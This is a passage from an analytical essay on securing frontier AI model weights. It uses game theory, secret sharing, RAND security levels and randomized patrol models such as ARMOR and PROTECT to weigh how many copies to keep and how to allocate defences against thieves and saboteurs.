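| Five blocks, two copies of each | 10 | 0.6% | 18% |

The nine-site arrangement is better than a single site on both measures, but only if the holder can afford to guard each of the nine as well as it guarded the one. For this reason, Levitin and colleagues include storage cost as a third objective. Their search algorithm finds the arrangements that cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on another, and the defender chooses among them.

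The risks also depend on whether a thief can mix blocks from different copies. Suppose there are three blocks, with two copies of each, spread over six sites. If the copies are interchangeable, theft succeeds 4.7% of the time and destruction 12%. If the holder encrypts the two sets separately, so that blocks from one are useless with blocks from the other, the chance of theft falls to 1.6% but the chance of destruction rises to 24%. Kovenock and Roberson analyse the structure of the second arrangement, a collection of best-shot networks in which the defender loses if any one network falls.

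A holder that keeps only full copies has a simpler choice. With the same 20% risks, moving from one copy to two raises the chance of theft from 20% to 36% and lowers the chance of total destruction from 20% to 4%. Both change by 16 percentage points, so the second copy reduces the expected loss only if destruction would be worse than theft. A third copy adds 12.8 points to the risk of theft and removes only 3.2 points from the risk of destruction, so it reduces the expected loss only if destruction would be more than four times as bad as theft. For a fourth copy, destruction would have to be more than sixteen times as bad.

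A company that lost every copy of a model could pay to train it again. If theft could do the kind of public harm that Khanna described, it would usually be worse than losing every copy, and extra copies would be hard to justify as insurance against loss. Holders have other reasons to keep them, such as serving customers from more than one data centre.

### Secret sharing

If a file of weights is cut into blocks, a single block may still be useful to a thief. RAND warned in 2024 that many models are built from partly separate "expert" networks, and that a thief with perhaps a quarter of the weights might already have dangerous capabilities. If any quarter is enough, storing each quarter at a different site gives the thief four chances to succeed. With a 20% risk at each site, theft would succeed 59% of the time, rather than the 0.2% that the formula for blocks gives.

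Secret sharing solves this problem. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. It divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

The method works because three points determine a parabola but two do not. Suppose the secret is 42, and any three of five sites should be able to recover it. The holder picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and forms the curve y = 42 + 5x + 3x². The five sites receive the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. Any three of these points determine the whole curve, including its height at x = 0, which is the secret. For the first three sites, the calculation is 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42.

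A thief with only two points can draw a suitable curve through them for any value of the secret, so the thief learns nothing about it. In practice, the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret fit the two shares equally well. For a threshold of k shares, the holder uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients.

Each share is as large as the secret, so splitting a terabyte of weights among five sites would take five terabytes. It is easier to encrypt the weights and split the key into shares. RAND's measures for SL2 already call for encryption with 256-bit keys, which are only 32 bytes long. Every site can then keep a full encrypted copy of the weights and one share of the key.

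With a threshold of three out of five and a 20% risk at each site, a thief succeeds 5.8% of the time. A saboteur has the same chance, because destroying three shares leaves the holder with too few. Changing the threshold lowers one risk and raises the other. A threshold of two raises the risk of theft to 26% and lowers the risk of destruction to 0.7%, and a threshold of four does the reverse. A threshold of five out of nine, at nine equally secure sites, reduces both risks to 2%, which is lower on both counts than the nine-site arrangement of blocks and copies.

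RAND's SL5 measures favour secrecy over survival even more strongly. They allow no other way to retrieve the keys, so a holder that lost the keys would also lose the encrypted weights.

The same principle applies to people. RAND's SL3 measures let at most 20 people make copies of the weights, and require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy. Suppose each of the 20 has an independent 1% chance of working for an adversary. The chance that an adversary could get a copy through them is 18% if one person can make it alone, and 1.7% if it takes any two. The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues likewise requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, one of them a custodian with the highest level of vetting. It suggests enforcing this with cryptography that splits the knowledge needed between the two.

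Assuming independence is optimistic here, because a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee may have recruited another, and two colleagues may share a grievance.

### Weights in use

A model has to use its weights to answer a question, and secret sharing protects them much less during that use. Thiergart and colleagues note that sensitive data must be unencrypted during computation, which makes the processors an attractive target for physical attack. They want the chips to resist tampering and perhaps to erase their contents if they detect it. A large model is spread over many chips, but these are normally in the same facility, so an attacker who controls the facility may be able to reach them all.

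Suppose a holder keeps key shares at five sites, any three of which are enough to recover the key, and runs the model at a sixth. A thief can get the weights by collecting three shares or by breaking into the sixth site. If each site has a 20% chance of being breached, the thief succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 5.8% if the sixth site didn't exist. If five separate sites run the model instead of one, the thief succeeds 69% of the time, barely more often than if the shares were perfectly safe. Secret sharing is therefore most useful for weights that nobody is running, such as a backup, a retired model or one awaiting release.

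Cryptographers have devised ways to compute on shares without assembling them. These methods require constant communication between the sites and much more computation, so they are poorly suited to frontier models. The SL5 standard would also be an obstacle, since it forbids direct network connections between the enclaves that hold weights.

RAND's alternative is to let people use the weights without being able to read them. At SL3, one option is a server that accepts any program but releases very little data. In RAND's example, the server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a terabyte would take almost 300 years. But a thief may need only part of the file or a compressed version, so RAND recommends treating the weights as no more than a tenth of their actual size, which would reduce the time to less than 30 years. Its experts disagreed over whether such limits were an excellent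 tool or an ineffective one that would seriously hinder legitimate work.

### A flaw that every site shares

The calculations so far assume that each site is breached independently of the others. In practice, sites may use the same software, chips or contractor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flaw in shared software lets an attacker breach all five sites at once. Otherwise, each site has an independent 11.1% chance of being breached. The total risk at each site is still 20%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2.

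The chance that at least one site falls is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.889⁵), or 50%. The chance that all five fall is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵, or just over 10%.

| What the attacker needs | Independent sites | Sites with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Any one copy | 67% | 50% |
| Any three of five pieces | 5.8% | 11% |
| All five copies | 0.03% | 10% |

The average number of breached sites is one in both cases. The shared flaw makes breaches more likely to coincide, which raises both the chance that all five sites fall and the chance that none does. A thief who needs one copy gains nothing from the other four, so breaches that coincide do the holder less damage. But someone who relies on a spare copy surviving, or on three pieces never being taken together, needs the sites to fail at different times. If the entire 20% risk came from a shared flaw, every figure in the right-hand column would be 20%,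 and five sites would be no different from one.

Common software helps against theft because it gives the thief fewer different systems to try. If each site ran its own software, with its own 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. With common software it is 10%. Under these assumptions, common software would still be safer against theft even if attackers were four times as likely to find a flaw in it as in any one of the separate systems.

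Attackers might well be more likely to find a flaw in widely used software. RAND observes that well-resourced attackers invest heavily in such flaws because they can exploit them in many operations at little extra cost. Using a flaw also risks exposing it, which might make a state reluctant to use it on an unimportant target, but frontier weights are unlikely to be unimportant.

Spare copies may not protect against a destructive attack. RAND's list of attacks on common software includes NotPetya, malware that wiped data at many organisations and caused damage estimated at more than $10 billion. A company with five copies on identical systems could lose them all to a similar attack, though a copy on disconnected storage might survive.

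Diversity within a single site has a different effect. The SL5 standard pairs encryption devices, and an attacker has to defeat both, so a flaw in one is not enough. RAND similarly calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A holder worried about theft therefore has reason to use different products for successive layers within each site, but the same well-tested combination at every site. A holder worried about destruction would want the sites to differ as well. The American government's security catalogue, on which the SL5 standard builds, warns that diversity also adds complexity and can lead to mistakes.

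### Advice on copies of weights

RAND's 2024 advice to limit copies came from a study that covered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not tampering with models or losing them. RAND's rules become stricter with each security level (SL). At SL1, the weights are mainly in ordinary cloud data centres, though copies may exist elsewhere. SL2 allows them only on servers, not laptops. Unrecorded copies can still exist, but the company must either prevent copies that break the rules or search for them regularly.

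At SL3, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed places. RAND allows separate copies for training, research and serving customers, but researchers cannot make their own. Some of the people RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. At SL5, all weights that are not serving customers are on a completely isolated network.

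RAND was concerned about less secure extra copies, but it set no maximum number of copies. Nevo's later proposal for SL5 still lists such copies among the ways to bypass a company's main defences.

The 2026 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to keep models available and unaltered as well as secret. It notes that a state might want to deny a rival advanced AI as much as acquire it for itself. A holder may have several weight enclaves at different facilities, and each must meet the full requirements. The encrypted media used for large transfers between enclaves also hold copies of the weights, which the holder must guard until they are erased.

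The standard also distinguishes buildings designed only to prevent the theft of weights and keys from those that must also resist sabotage and protect research secrets. A holder could therefore decide that a backup site needs different construction from a site that runs the model. Such planning is harder for research know-how. Spreading it among many people protects it only if each person knows a part that is useless on its own. If several researchers each know the whole idea, an attacker can get it from any one of them.

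## Where the attacker strikes after seeing the defences

An attacker who can get what it wants from any one of several sites has good reason to look for the easiest. So far the defender has divided its budget equally among similar sites, which gives the attacker no reason to prefer one. When the sites differ in value and the attacker can see how well each one is guarded, the defender has to consider which site the attacker will choose as well as whether the attack will succeed.

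### Powell's model

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses a game in which the defender divides a fixed budget among its sites and the attacker then strikes one. In his baseline case the sites are independent, meaning that money spent at one does not affect any other.

The attacker strikes the site with the highest expected gain, which is the value of a success there multiplied by its probability. The defender can foresee this, so it should choose the minmax allocation, which divides the budget so that the highest expected gain is as low as possible.

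Suppose three sites are worth 100, 60 and 20 to both sides, and the chance of a breach at a site with defence spending d is e^(−d). With no defences, the attacker strikes the site worth 100. The defender should spend the first 0.51 of its budget there, which lowers the attacker's expected gain from that site to 60. It should then divide further spending between the first two sites, because spending on only one would send the attacker to the other. The third site needs no defence until the expected gain from each of the first two has fallen to 20, which takes a total budget of 2.71.

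With a budget of 2, the defender therefore spends 1.26 on the first site, 0.74 on the second and nothing on the third. The table compares this split with other ways of spending the same budget.

| Division of a budget of 2 | Site worth 100 | Site worth 60 | Site worth 20 | Attacker's best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the largest | 13.5 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Equal shares | 51.3 | 30.8 | 10.3 | 51.3 |
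| In proportion to value | 32.9 | 30.8 | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Minmax | 28.5 | 28.5 | 20 | 28.5 |

The defender does not need to guard the third site, because an attacker who can get 28.5 elsewhere will not attack a site worth 20, even if it is unguarded.

If the defender instead merges the sites into one worth 180, the attacker's best option is worth 180 × e^(−2), or 24.4, so merging is better for the defender. With a budget of 1, keeping the sites separate is better, because the minmax allocation limits the attacker to 47, compared with 66 for a merged site. The two arrangements are equal at a budget of 1.69, close to the threshold of 1.65 for merging three equal sites.

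The breach function matters as much here as it did with equal sites. Under the ratio form with an attack effort of 1, a budget of 2 limits the attacker to 40 with three sites and 60 with one, and spreading is better for the defender at every budget.

### Measures that protect every site

Powell also lets the defender spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites at once if they succeed. Suppose a unit of spending on intelligence does 70% as much at every site as a unit of guarding does at one, so it multiplies each site's chance of a breach by e^(−0.7). The defender in the example should spend 0.51 on the largest site, as before, and the remaining 1.49 on intelligence. The value of the attacker's best option then falls to 21.2.

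This is better than the 24.4 for a single merged site, where intelligence adds nothing because guards do more. With a budget of 2, a good shared measure therefore makes spreading better than consolidating. The advantage of shared measures grows with the number of sites. When the attacker is indifferent between two sites, each unit of guarding has to be split between them, so intelligence is the better choice if it does more than half as much at each site as guards would. With ten such sites, it only has to do more than a tenth as much. Government counter-espionage that disrupts operations against every AI company would be a shared measure.

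In another of Powell's settings, part of the threat is not strategic. His example is public health, where the same defences may help against both a bioterror attack and a natural outbreak. Nobody chooses where a natural outbreak happens, so the defender cannot ignore a small site just because an attacker would not choose it. Suppose half of all threats come from the attacker and half are accidents at the site worth 20. The defender should now move 0.23 of its budget of 2 to that site. This raises the expected loss from the attacker's best option from 28.5 to 31.9 but reduces the expected loss from an accident from 20 to 16, so the average falls slightly, from 24.2 to 23.9.

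### When the two sides value different things

The example assumed a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. This is a strong assumption, because a thief may want a model that its owner could easily replace, or overlook one whose loss would be a disaster.

Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that the defender should still use the minmax allocation. Blotto games are an old family in which two players divide their forces among several fronts at the same time, and they often have very complicated solutions based on random choice. In Powell's much simpler sequential version, the defender always chooses the same division, and the attacker then strikes whichever of its equally good options hurts the defender least.

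An example shows why that last part holds, though it sounds too generous to the defender. Suppose the attacker values the sites at 100, 60 and 20, while the defender would lose 50, 200 and 20. The minmax allocation depends on the attacker's values, so it is still 1.26, 0.74 and nothing. The attacker is indifferent between the first two sites, but the defender would lose 14 on average from an attack on the first and 95 from an attack on the second.

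Moving a lot of money to the second site, where the defender has much more to lose, would make the first site easier to breach. The attacker would then strictly prefer the first site, and the defender's expected loss would rise above 14. Moving money to the first site would be far worse, because it would send the attacker to the second. At the minmax allocation, moving a very small amount to the second site is enough to make the attacker prefer the first. An attacker would therefore gain nothing by threatening to choose the second site when the two are tied.

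Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack*, reach a related result for a government that also chooses its total spending. If the government knows which of two targets the terrorist values more, it gives that target more security, even if the government values the other more. A defender who considers only which assets it values most can therefore protect the wrong ones.

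### When the attacker's aims are unknown

In practice, defenders rarely know how much an attacker values each site. Powell covers this case in the fourth of his settings, and *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) builds its model around it. In that model, the attacker knows how much it would gain at each site and strikes one of them after seeing the defences. The defender knows its own losses but has only a probability distribution for the attacker's gains.

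Bier (2005), in a less technical account of the same research, explains that in earlier models the best defence was generally to guard only one or a few targets, the most valuable, vulnerable or attractive. Real defenders hedge, because they may have guessed wrong about what the attacker wants. Bier notes that nobody would spend the entire American security budget on smallpox, however terrible an attack might be, because the attackers might not have any.

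Guarding one site makes an attack on the others more likely, so a defender who is uncertain of the attacker's aims can make a site "too secure". Suppose the defender would lose 60 from a breach at site A and 100 from one at site B. An attack on B has a 50% chance of succeeding, which the defender cannot reduce. The attacker's value for each site is equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum, independently of the other. The table shows the results of different levels of security at A.

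| Chance of a breach if A is attacked | Chance that the attacker chooses A | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50 |
| 20% | 20% | 42.4 |
| 42% | 42% | 39.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 40 |

Perfect security at A gives the worst result in the table, because every attack then goes to B. The defender would turn it down even if it were free. The example depends on the defender being unable to improve B, which it would much rather do, so it does not show that security is generally harmful.

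The defender may also do best to leave a site unguarded even though it might be attacked. In Powell's baseline example, nobody strikes the unguarded third site. In the model by Bier and colleagues, the defender cannot rule out an attack on an unguarded site, but the attack may be so unlikely, or the loss so small, that the money does more good elsewhere. Bier applies this to American homeland security grants, which guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the total. She argues that generous grants to low-risk places can both waste money and deflect attacks towards places where the damage would be greater.

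When there are many similar sites, it may not be worth guarding any of them. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, an attack on any one would cause a loss of 100, and guarding a site costs 1. Guarding them all would cost 1,000 to prevent a loss of 100. If the defender guarded only a few, the attacker would strike one of the others. Bier concludes that spending on individual sites is worthwhile only if the defender can focus it on a few attractive targets. Consolidating sites can make this possible, but it also creates a target that the attacker is sure to notice.

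The results depend on what the defender thinks the attacker cares about. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) applied the model to ten American urban areas, using rankings from two hypothetical experts. They first described each area only by its population and expected property losses from terrorism. The model gave Washington more protection than San Francisco, although San Francisco had higher expected losses ($57 million against $36 million) and the first expert had ranked it as the more attractive target. When Wang and Bier added air departures and bridge traffic, San Francisco received more protection than Washington.

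### Attacks that are not worth making

An attacker may also choose not to attack. Bier and colleagues model this choice as an outside option, whose value accounts for the cost of an attack, the risk of retaliation and other uses of the attacker's resources. The attacker strikes only if some site is worth more to it than the outside option.

In the three-site example with a budget of 2, attacking the merged site is worth 24.4 to the attacker and attacking the separate sites is worth 28.5, so an outside option worth 26 would deter an attack only if the sites were merged. With a budget of 1, an outside option worth 50 would deter an attack on the separate sites but not on the merged one. The arrangement that gives the attacker less to gain is therefore more likely to deter an attack.

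A better outside option for the attacker can either raise or lower how much the defender should spend. Suppose each unit of defence costs the defender 10. If the attacker's outside option is worth 10, deterrence is slightly too expensive, and the defender should buy 2.7 units and accept an attack. If the outside option is worth 15, the defender should buy 3.6 units, which deters the attacker completely. If it is worth 50, 0.9 units are enough. For a thief of frontier weights, the outside option includes using an open-weight model or extracting a rival's abilities through its public service. When these alternatives improve, a holder might need less security to make theft unattractive, or might find that full deterrence has become affordable.

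### Publishing the defences

Bier and colleagues find that in their model the defender should publish its plans, though most people would expect it to hide them. If the attacker cannot see the defences, the two sides are in effect choosing at the same time. A defender who publishes can divide its defences among the sites just as it would have in secret, so it does at least as well, and it may be able to steer the attacker towards a less damaging target.

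The earlier example in which the defender would lose 50, 200 and 20 shows how much this can matter. With public defences, the attacker strikes the first site, and the defender's expected loss is 14. With secret defences, the defender cannot steer the attack. In the solution, the defender divides its budget as before, but the attacker strikes the first site 87% of the time and the second 13% of the time. The expected loss rises to 25 entirely because of this change in where the attacker strikes.

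If both sides valued the sites at 100, 60 and 20, the expected loss would be 28.5 whether the defences were public or secret. Making the defences public helps in this example only because the attacker cares less than the defender about the difference between the targets.

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, give another reason for openness. They argue that revealing a known weakness can be worthwhile if the target would otherwise remain poorly defended. Their example is a set of reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, on weaknesses in the security of commercial nuclear power plants. The reports might have been useful to terrorists, but they helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. This argument applies best where a site's owner does not bear all the harm from a breach and needs outside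 pressure to improve security.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing a plan is more dangerous when it reveals something the attacker did not know. Powell's companion paper, *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), considers a defender who knows which sites are vulnerable and an attacker who does not. Extra spending at a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also reveal to the attacker that the site is weak.

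Suppose two sites are each worth 100. One has a hidden flaw and a 60% chance of being breached if attacked, and the other has a 20% chance. The attacker knows that one site is flawed but not which, so it guesses, and the expected loss is 40. If the defender visibly spends its whole budget on the flawed site, it cuts that site's risk to 45% but reveals the flaw. The attacker then strikes there, and the expected loss rises to 45. If the defender instead spends equally on both sites and cuts each risk by 8 percentage points, the attacker still has to guess, and the expected loss falls to 32.

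The answer changes if the flaw is easy to fix. If the same money would cut the risk at the flawed site to 10%, the defender should spend it there. The attacker would learn which site had been weak but would then prefer the other one, and the expected loss would be 20.

Powell's general result is similar. When vulnerable sites are at least as hard to improve as the others, keeping their weaknesses secret generally matters more than fixing them, and the defender should allocate its resources the same way whatever it knows about those weaknesses. Fixing vulnerable sites may be worth the loss of secrecy when they are easier to improve than the others.

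Bier acknowledges other limits to the case for publicity. Her model assumes that the first dollar spent at a site does the most good and that defences can be divided as finely as the defender likes. An air marshal cannot be split between flights, so an airline is better off hiding which flights carry one. The argument for guarding at random begins with defences that cannot be divided. The model also assumes that the attacker knows what each site is worth. A hacker looking for proprietary data may not know which machine holds it, and may take heavy security as a clue. Better defences could also attract hackers who enjoy breaking into well-defended systems. Mathews and Lowenberg cite later models in which secrecy can be best because each side is unsure of the other's capabilities or efforts.

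### Do attackers switch targets?

The best-known evidence comes from aviation. Airports began installing metal detectors in January 1973, and Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) found that these were the most successful of four anti-terrorism policies. The others were better security for American embassies, tougher laws under President Reagan and the April 1986 air strike on Libya.

But some of the violence seems to have moved elsewhere. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler 1993, online 2013) used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to examine how a policy against one type of attack affected the others. It found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings. Simple switching would not predict the fall in diplomatic incidents. Some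 types of attack evidently go together, so making one harder can also reduce another.

In *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, Brandt and Sandler (2010) divided targets into officials, the military, businesses and private parties, and used a statistical method that detects sudden changes in the rate of attacks. They found that terrorists changed their choice of target as some became harder to attack. According to Mathews and Lowenberg's summary, attacks on businesses and private individuals rose as governments defended official and military targets more successfully. Brandt and Sandler also attributed part of the shift to changes in terrorists' tastes and sponsorship.

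These studies support the assumption that attackers respond to defences, but they do not show that defences merely move attacks around, because the new attacks may do less harm than the ones prevented. A kidnapping, for example, usually threatens fewer people than a hijacking. CrimeSolutions, a website of the US Department of Justice, rates airport security screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review also finds that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but says only that there "may" be displacement as well. It reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures, so even this relatively well-studied case is not a firm basis for predicting how much attackers will switch.

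### What a thief of weights can see

A foreign intelligence service can learn a good deal about a holder's defences before it attacks. It can watch construction, read job advertisements and study published standards. If it gets into the holder's network, it may have months to look around before anyone notices. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) argues that a prudent defender should assume that terrorists have all the information they need. The same assumption seems reasonable for states that want frontier weights.

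Assuming that the attacker sees the defences can be too cautious if it leads a holder to give away what the attacker does not yet know. A company is likely to know more than outsiders about the flaws in its own systems. If it suddenly rebuilds one of three data centres, it may show a thief where to strike in the meantime. A rule that every site must meet the same standard, like the SL5 rule for weight enclaves, gives away less, because publishing it does not reveal which company or building falls short.

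### How easily a thief of weights can switch

Terrorists often have many possible targets. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) defines terrorism partly by its aim of intimidating a large audience beyond the immediate victims, and an attack on a train may do that as well as an attack on an airport. Someone stealing weights wants something more specific, so how easily they can switch targets depends on where else they can get it.

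Copies of the same model are perfect substitutes for an attacker. If a holder keeps full copies worth 100 at three sites and has a budget of 2, the minmax allocation is an equal split, and the attacker's best option is worth 51. If the holder spent the same budget guarding a single copy, that option would be worth 13.5. Leaving any one of the three copies unguarded would give the attacker the full 100, which is the danger RAND saw in less secure extra copies. The attacker's ability to switch targets therefore strengthens the case for keeping fewer copies.

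Models from different companies are only partial substitutes. If the best model is worth 100 to a thief and the second-best is worth 95, spending 0.05 on the first makes the thief indifferent between them, and further spending on the first alone only sends the thief to the second. If the second-best model is worth 20, the thief becomes indifferent only when spending on the first reaches 1.61. Bier similarly notes that if a costly technology protects only buildings of more than 100 storeys, an attacker could choose one with 99. Guarding only the leading model makes sense if its lead is large, but several companies have recently held the lead or come close to it.

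Thieves can also switch methods. If the weights are better protected, a state might instead recruit employees, steal research know-how or extract more of the model's abilities through the public service, much as metal detectors seem to have led some terrorists to switch from hijacking to kidnapping. This may still be better for the defender, because extraction gives a rival only part of a model's ability, and a company can limit or monitor use of its public service, which it cannot do with a stolen copy.

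Nobody has measured any of this for weights, and there is little to measure because no thefts have been publicly confirmed. Powell, like Bier and colleagues, assumes that the attacker strikes only one site, perhaps because the attack exhausts its resources or exposes it. But a state with the resources that RAND describes could attack every leading AI company at once. Better defences at one company would then not divert the attack to the others, because they would already be under attack.

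## Guarding by random schedule

The minmax allocation divides a budget among sites, but a bomb-sniffing dog can work in only one airport terminal at a time. If the police always send the dog to the busiest terminal, an attacker who watches for a few weeks will choose the second busiest. If they rotate it in a fixed order, the attacker can work out where it will be. Choosing the terminal at random avoids both problems, as long as the more valuable targets are more likely to be guarded.

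Researchers model this situation as a Stackelberg security game. The defender has fewer guards than targets and first commits to a random schedule. Each target's coverage probability is the chance that it is guarded when attacked. The attacker can learn these probabilities by watching, but not which targets will be guarded on a particular day, and then strikes one target.

Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, describe each target by four payoffs, which depend on who receives them and whether a guard was there. They give this example:

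| | Guard present | No guard |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker's payoff | −10 | 30 |

With coverage c, the attacker's expected payoff is 30(1 − c) − 10c, or 30 − 40c. This reaches zero at 75% coverage, so an attacker who could choose not to attack, for a payoff of zero, would not strike a target with higher coverage. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss, since an attacker who fails may still value the publicity. The defender can also allow for several types of attacker with different payoffs, such as a 20% chance of a well-financed group and an 80% chance of an amateur.

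The case for publishing defences also applies to random schedules. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who announces "rock" will lose, but one who announces that they will choose at random with equal odds gives their opponent no advantage. Jain and colleagues cite a proof that being able to commit to a random plan never leaves a leader worse off.

The model is practical for large problems because the payoffs depend only on whether the struck target has a guard. There are more than 17 trillion ways to place ten guards among 100 targets, but the defender has to choose only 100 coverage probabilities. This simplification would fail for sites that hold shares of a cryptographic key, where losing one share matters only if others are lost too.

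### The coverage formula

The zero-sum version has a simple solution. Suppose an attack on a target worth v gains v for the attacker, at the defender's expense, if no guard is there, and nothing if one is. With coverage c, the attacker expects v(1 − c). As in the minmax allocation, the defender brings the most valuable targets down to a common level, K. Setting v(1 − c) = K gives

coverage = max(0, 1 − K/v)

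A target worth less than K gets no coverage. The defender sets K so that the coverage probabilities add up to the number of guards.

Suppose there are four targets worth 10, 6, 4 and 2, and that two guards work on half of the days and one on the other half, for an average of 1.5. If only the first three targets get coverage, then 3 − K(1/10 + 1/6 + 1/4) = 1.5, so K is 2.90. The fourth target is worth less than K, so leaving it out was right.

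| Value of target | Coverage | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.90 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

One schedule that produces these figures guards the targets worth 10 and 6 on 23% of days, those worth 10 and 4 on 27%, only the one worth 10 on 21%, and only the one worth 6 on 29%. The attacker may know these percentages but must not learn the day's choice, or even how many guards are working, because the target worth 4 is never covered on days with one guard.

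Simpler schedules do worse. If the defender gave all four targets equal odds of being guarded, the attacker could expect 6.25 from the most valuable one. If the defender set the odds in proportion to value, the attacker could expect 3.55, because the defender would not be considering how the attacker will respond.

### Guards who sometimes fail

If the defender instead puts all 22 units of value in one site, a guard can always be there, and the expected loss is zero, compared with 2.90 for four sites. This apparent advantage of consolidation depends entirely on the assumption that attacks on a guarded site never succeed.

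Suppose a fraction q of attacks on guarded sites succeed. The single site then loses 22q on average. At the separate sites, the attacker now expects v(1 − (1 − q)c). Setting this equal to K for the first three targets, and keeping total coverage at 1.5, gives K = 2.90 × (1 + q).

| Attacks that succeed despite a guard | Expected loss, one site | Expected loss, four sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.90 |
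| 5% | 1.10 | 3.05 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.30 | 3.34 |
| 20% | 4.40 | 3.48 |
| 30% | 6.60 | 3.77 |

Consolidation is better when 22q is less than 2.90 × (1 + q), or when q is below about 15%. A guard who fails one time in five is a serious problem when everything is in one place, but makes little difference at four sites, where the attacker would often have found no guard anyway.

The calculation assumes that the extra half guard adds nothing at the merged site. If a second guard is there half the time and independently stops attacks that get past the first at the same rate as the first guard does, the threshold rises to 26%. If both guards rely on the same faulty scanner, the threshold stays at 15%.

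With one guard and n equal sites, merging them all is better only if q is below 1/(n + 1). This threshold is 33% for two sites, 20% for four and 9% for ten, so merging many sites requires a better guard than merging two.

If each of the four sites held a full copy worth 22, the best schedule would cover each site 37.5% of the time, and the attacker could expect to gain 13.75 even against perfect guards. The threshold would then disappear, because one guarded site would be better unless the guard were completely useless.

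### Airport police and air marshals

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, software based on these games, since August 2007. In Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*, Milind Tambe, one of ARMOR's developers, recalled that the airport had six inbound roads and eight terminals, and too few officers and dogs to cover them all the time. ARMOR set the times and places for vehicle checkpoints and assigned the dogs to terminals.

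*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police had previously run one checkpoint a day, which stayed in place all day. Its location followed a fixed sequence that did not account for the importance of different targets. Jain and colleagues found that the police had made some random changes to the sequence but never used the same place two days running, a pattern an observer could exploit.

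In simulations, three dogs on ARMOR's schedule gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six dogs sent out with equal odds gave −1.47. These figures assume that attackers have the payoffs security experts supplied and respond to them rationally. To test the assumption of rationality, the developers paid volunteers to play a game about pirates and treasure against different schedules. ARMOR's schedules did better than equal odds in every condition, whether or not the players could observe the defence, but the volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

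The field data are harder to interpret. Checkpoints detected four drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. But a larger budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints instead of one, so they might have detected more offences with any schedule. In January 2009, seven stops turned up firearms. Taylor and colleagues took this as an encouraging though inconclusive sign that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers, but a driver with a gun isn't necessarily planning an attack. An assistant chief of the airport police told Congress that the airport was safer than it had been 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR.

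In October 2009, the Federal Air Marshal Service began a limited trial of related software, IRIS, to assign marshals to international flights. A marshal has to fly a tour that returns to the home city, so IRIS chooses among possible tours rather than single flights. Setting four payoffs for each of the 2,571 flights in one week of test data would have required 10,284 estimates. The developers scored features of flights instead, which cut the number to 114.

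In a simulation with invented payoffs, equal odds gave the defender 19% less than IRIS did. The service also ran its own evaluation before the trial but released no details.

### Coast Guard patrols in Boston

The Coast Guard has used a third program, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) drops the assumption that a guard always stops an attack. A crew can pass through an area quickly or stay longer, and the probability of stopping an attack there depends on which it does. If a short patrol has a 50% chance of stopping an attack, and the defender's payoff is 150 when the attack fails and −50 when it succeeds, the defender's average payoff is 50. Crews therefore have to choose between covering many areas lightly and covering fewer areas thoroughly.

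An and colleagues also assumed that attackers make mistakes. In their quantal response model, the attacker chooses each target with a probability proportional to e^(λ × expected gain), so a higher λ makes the attacker more likely to choose the best target. With their λ of 1.5, the attacker in the earlier example would strike the target worth 2 about 8% of the time, although each of the others has an expected gain of 2.90. The defender benefits from such mistakes, and a schedule that accounts for them can do better than the minmax one.

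The evaluation in Boston included actual patrol records. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another, and the most valuable areas did not consistently get the most visits. Afterwards, the weekly lull disappeared and visits to valuable areas became steadier. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, without any extra boats. However, the crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, which may explain some of the improvement.

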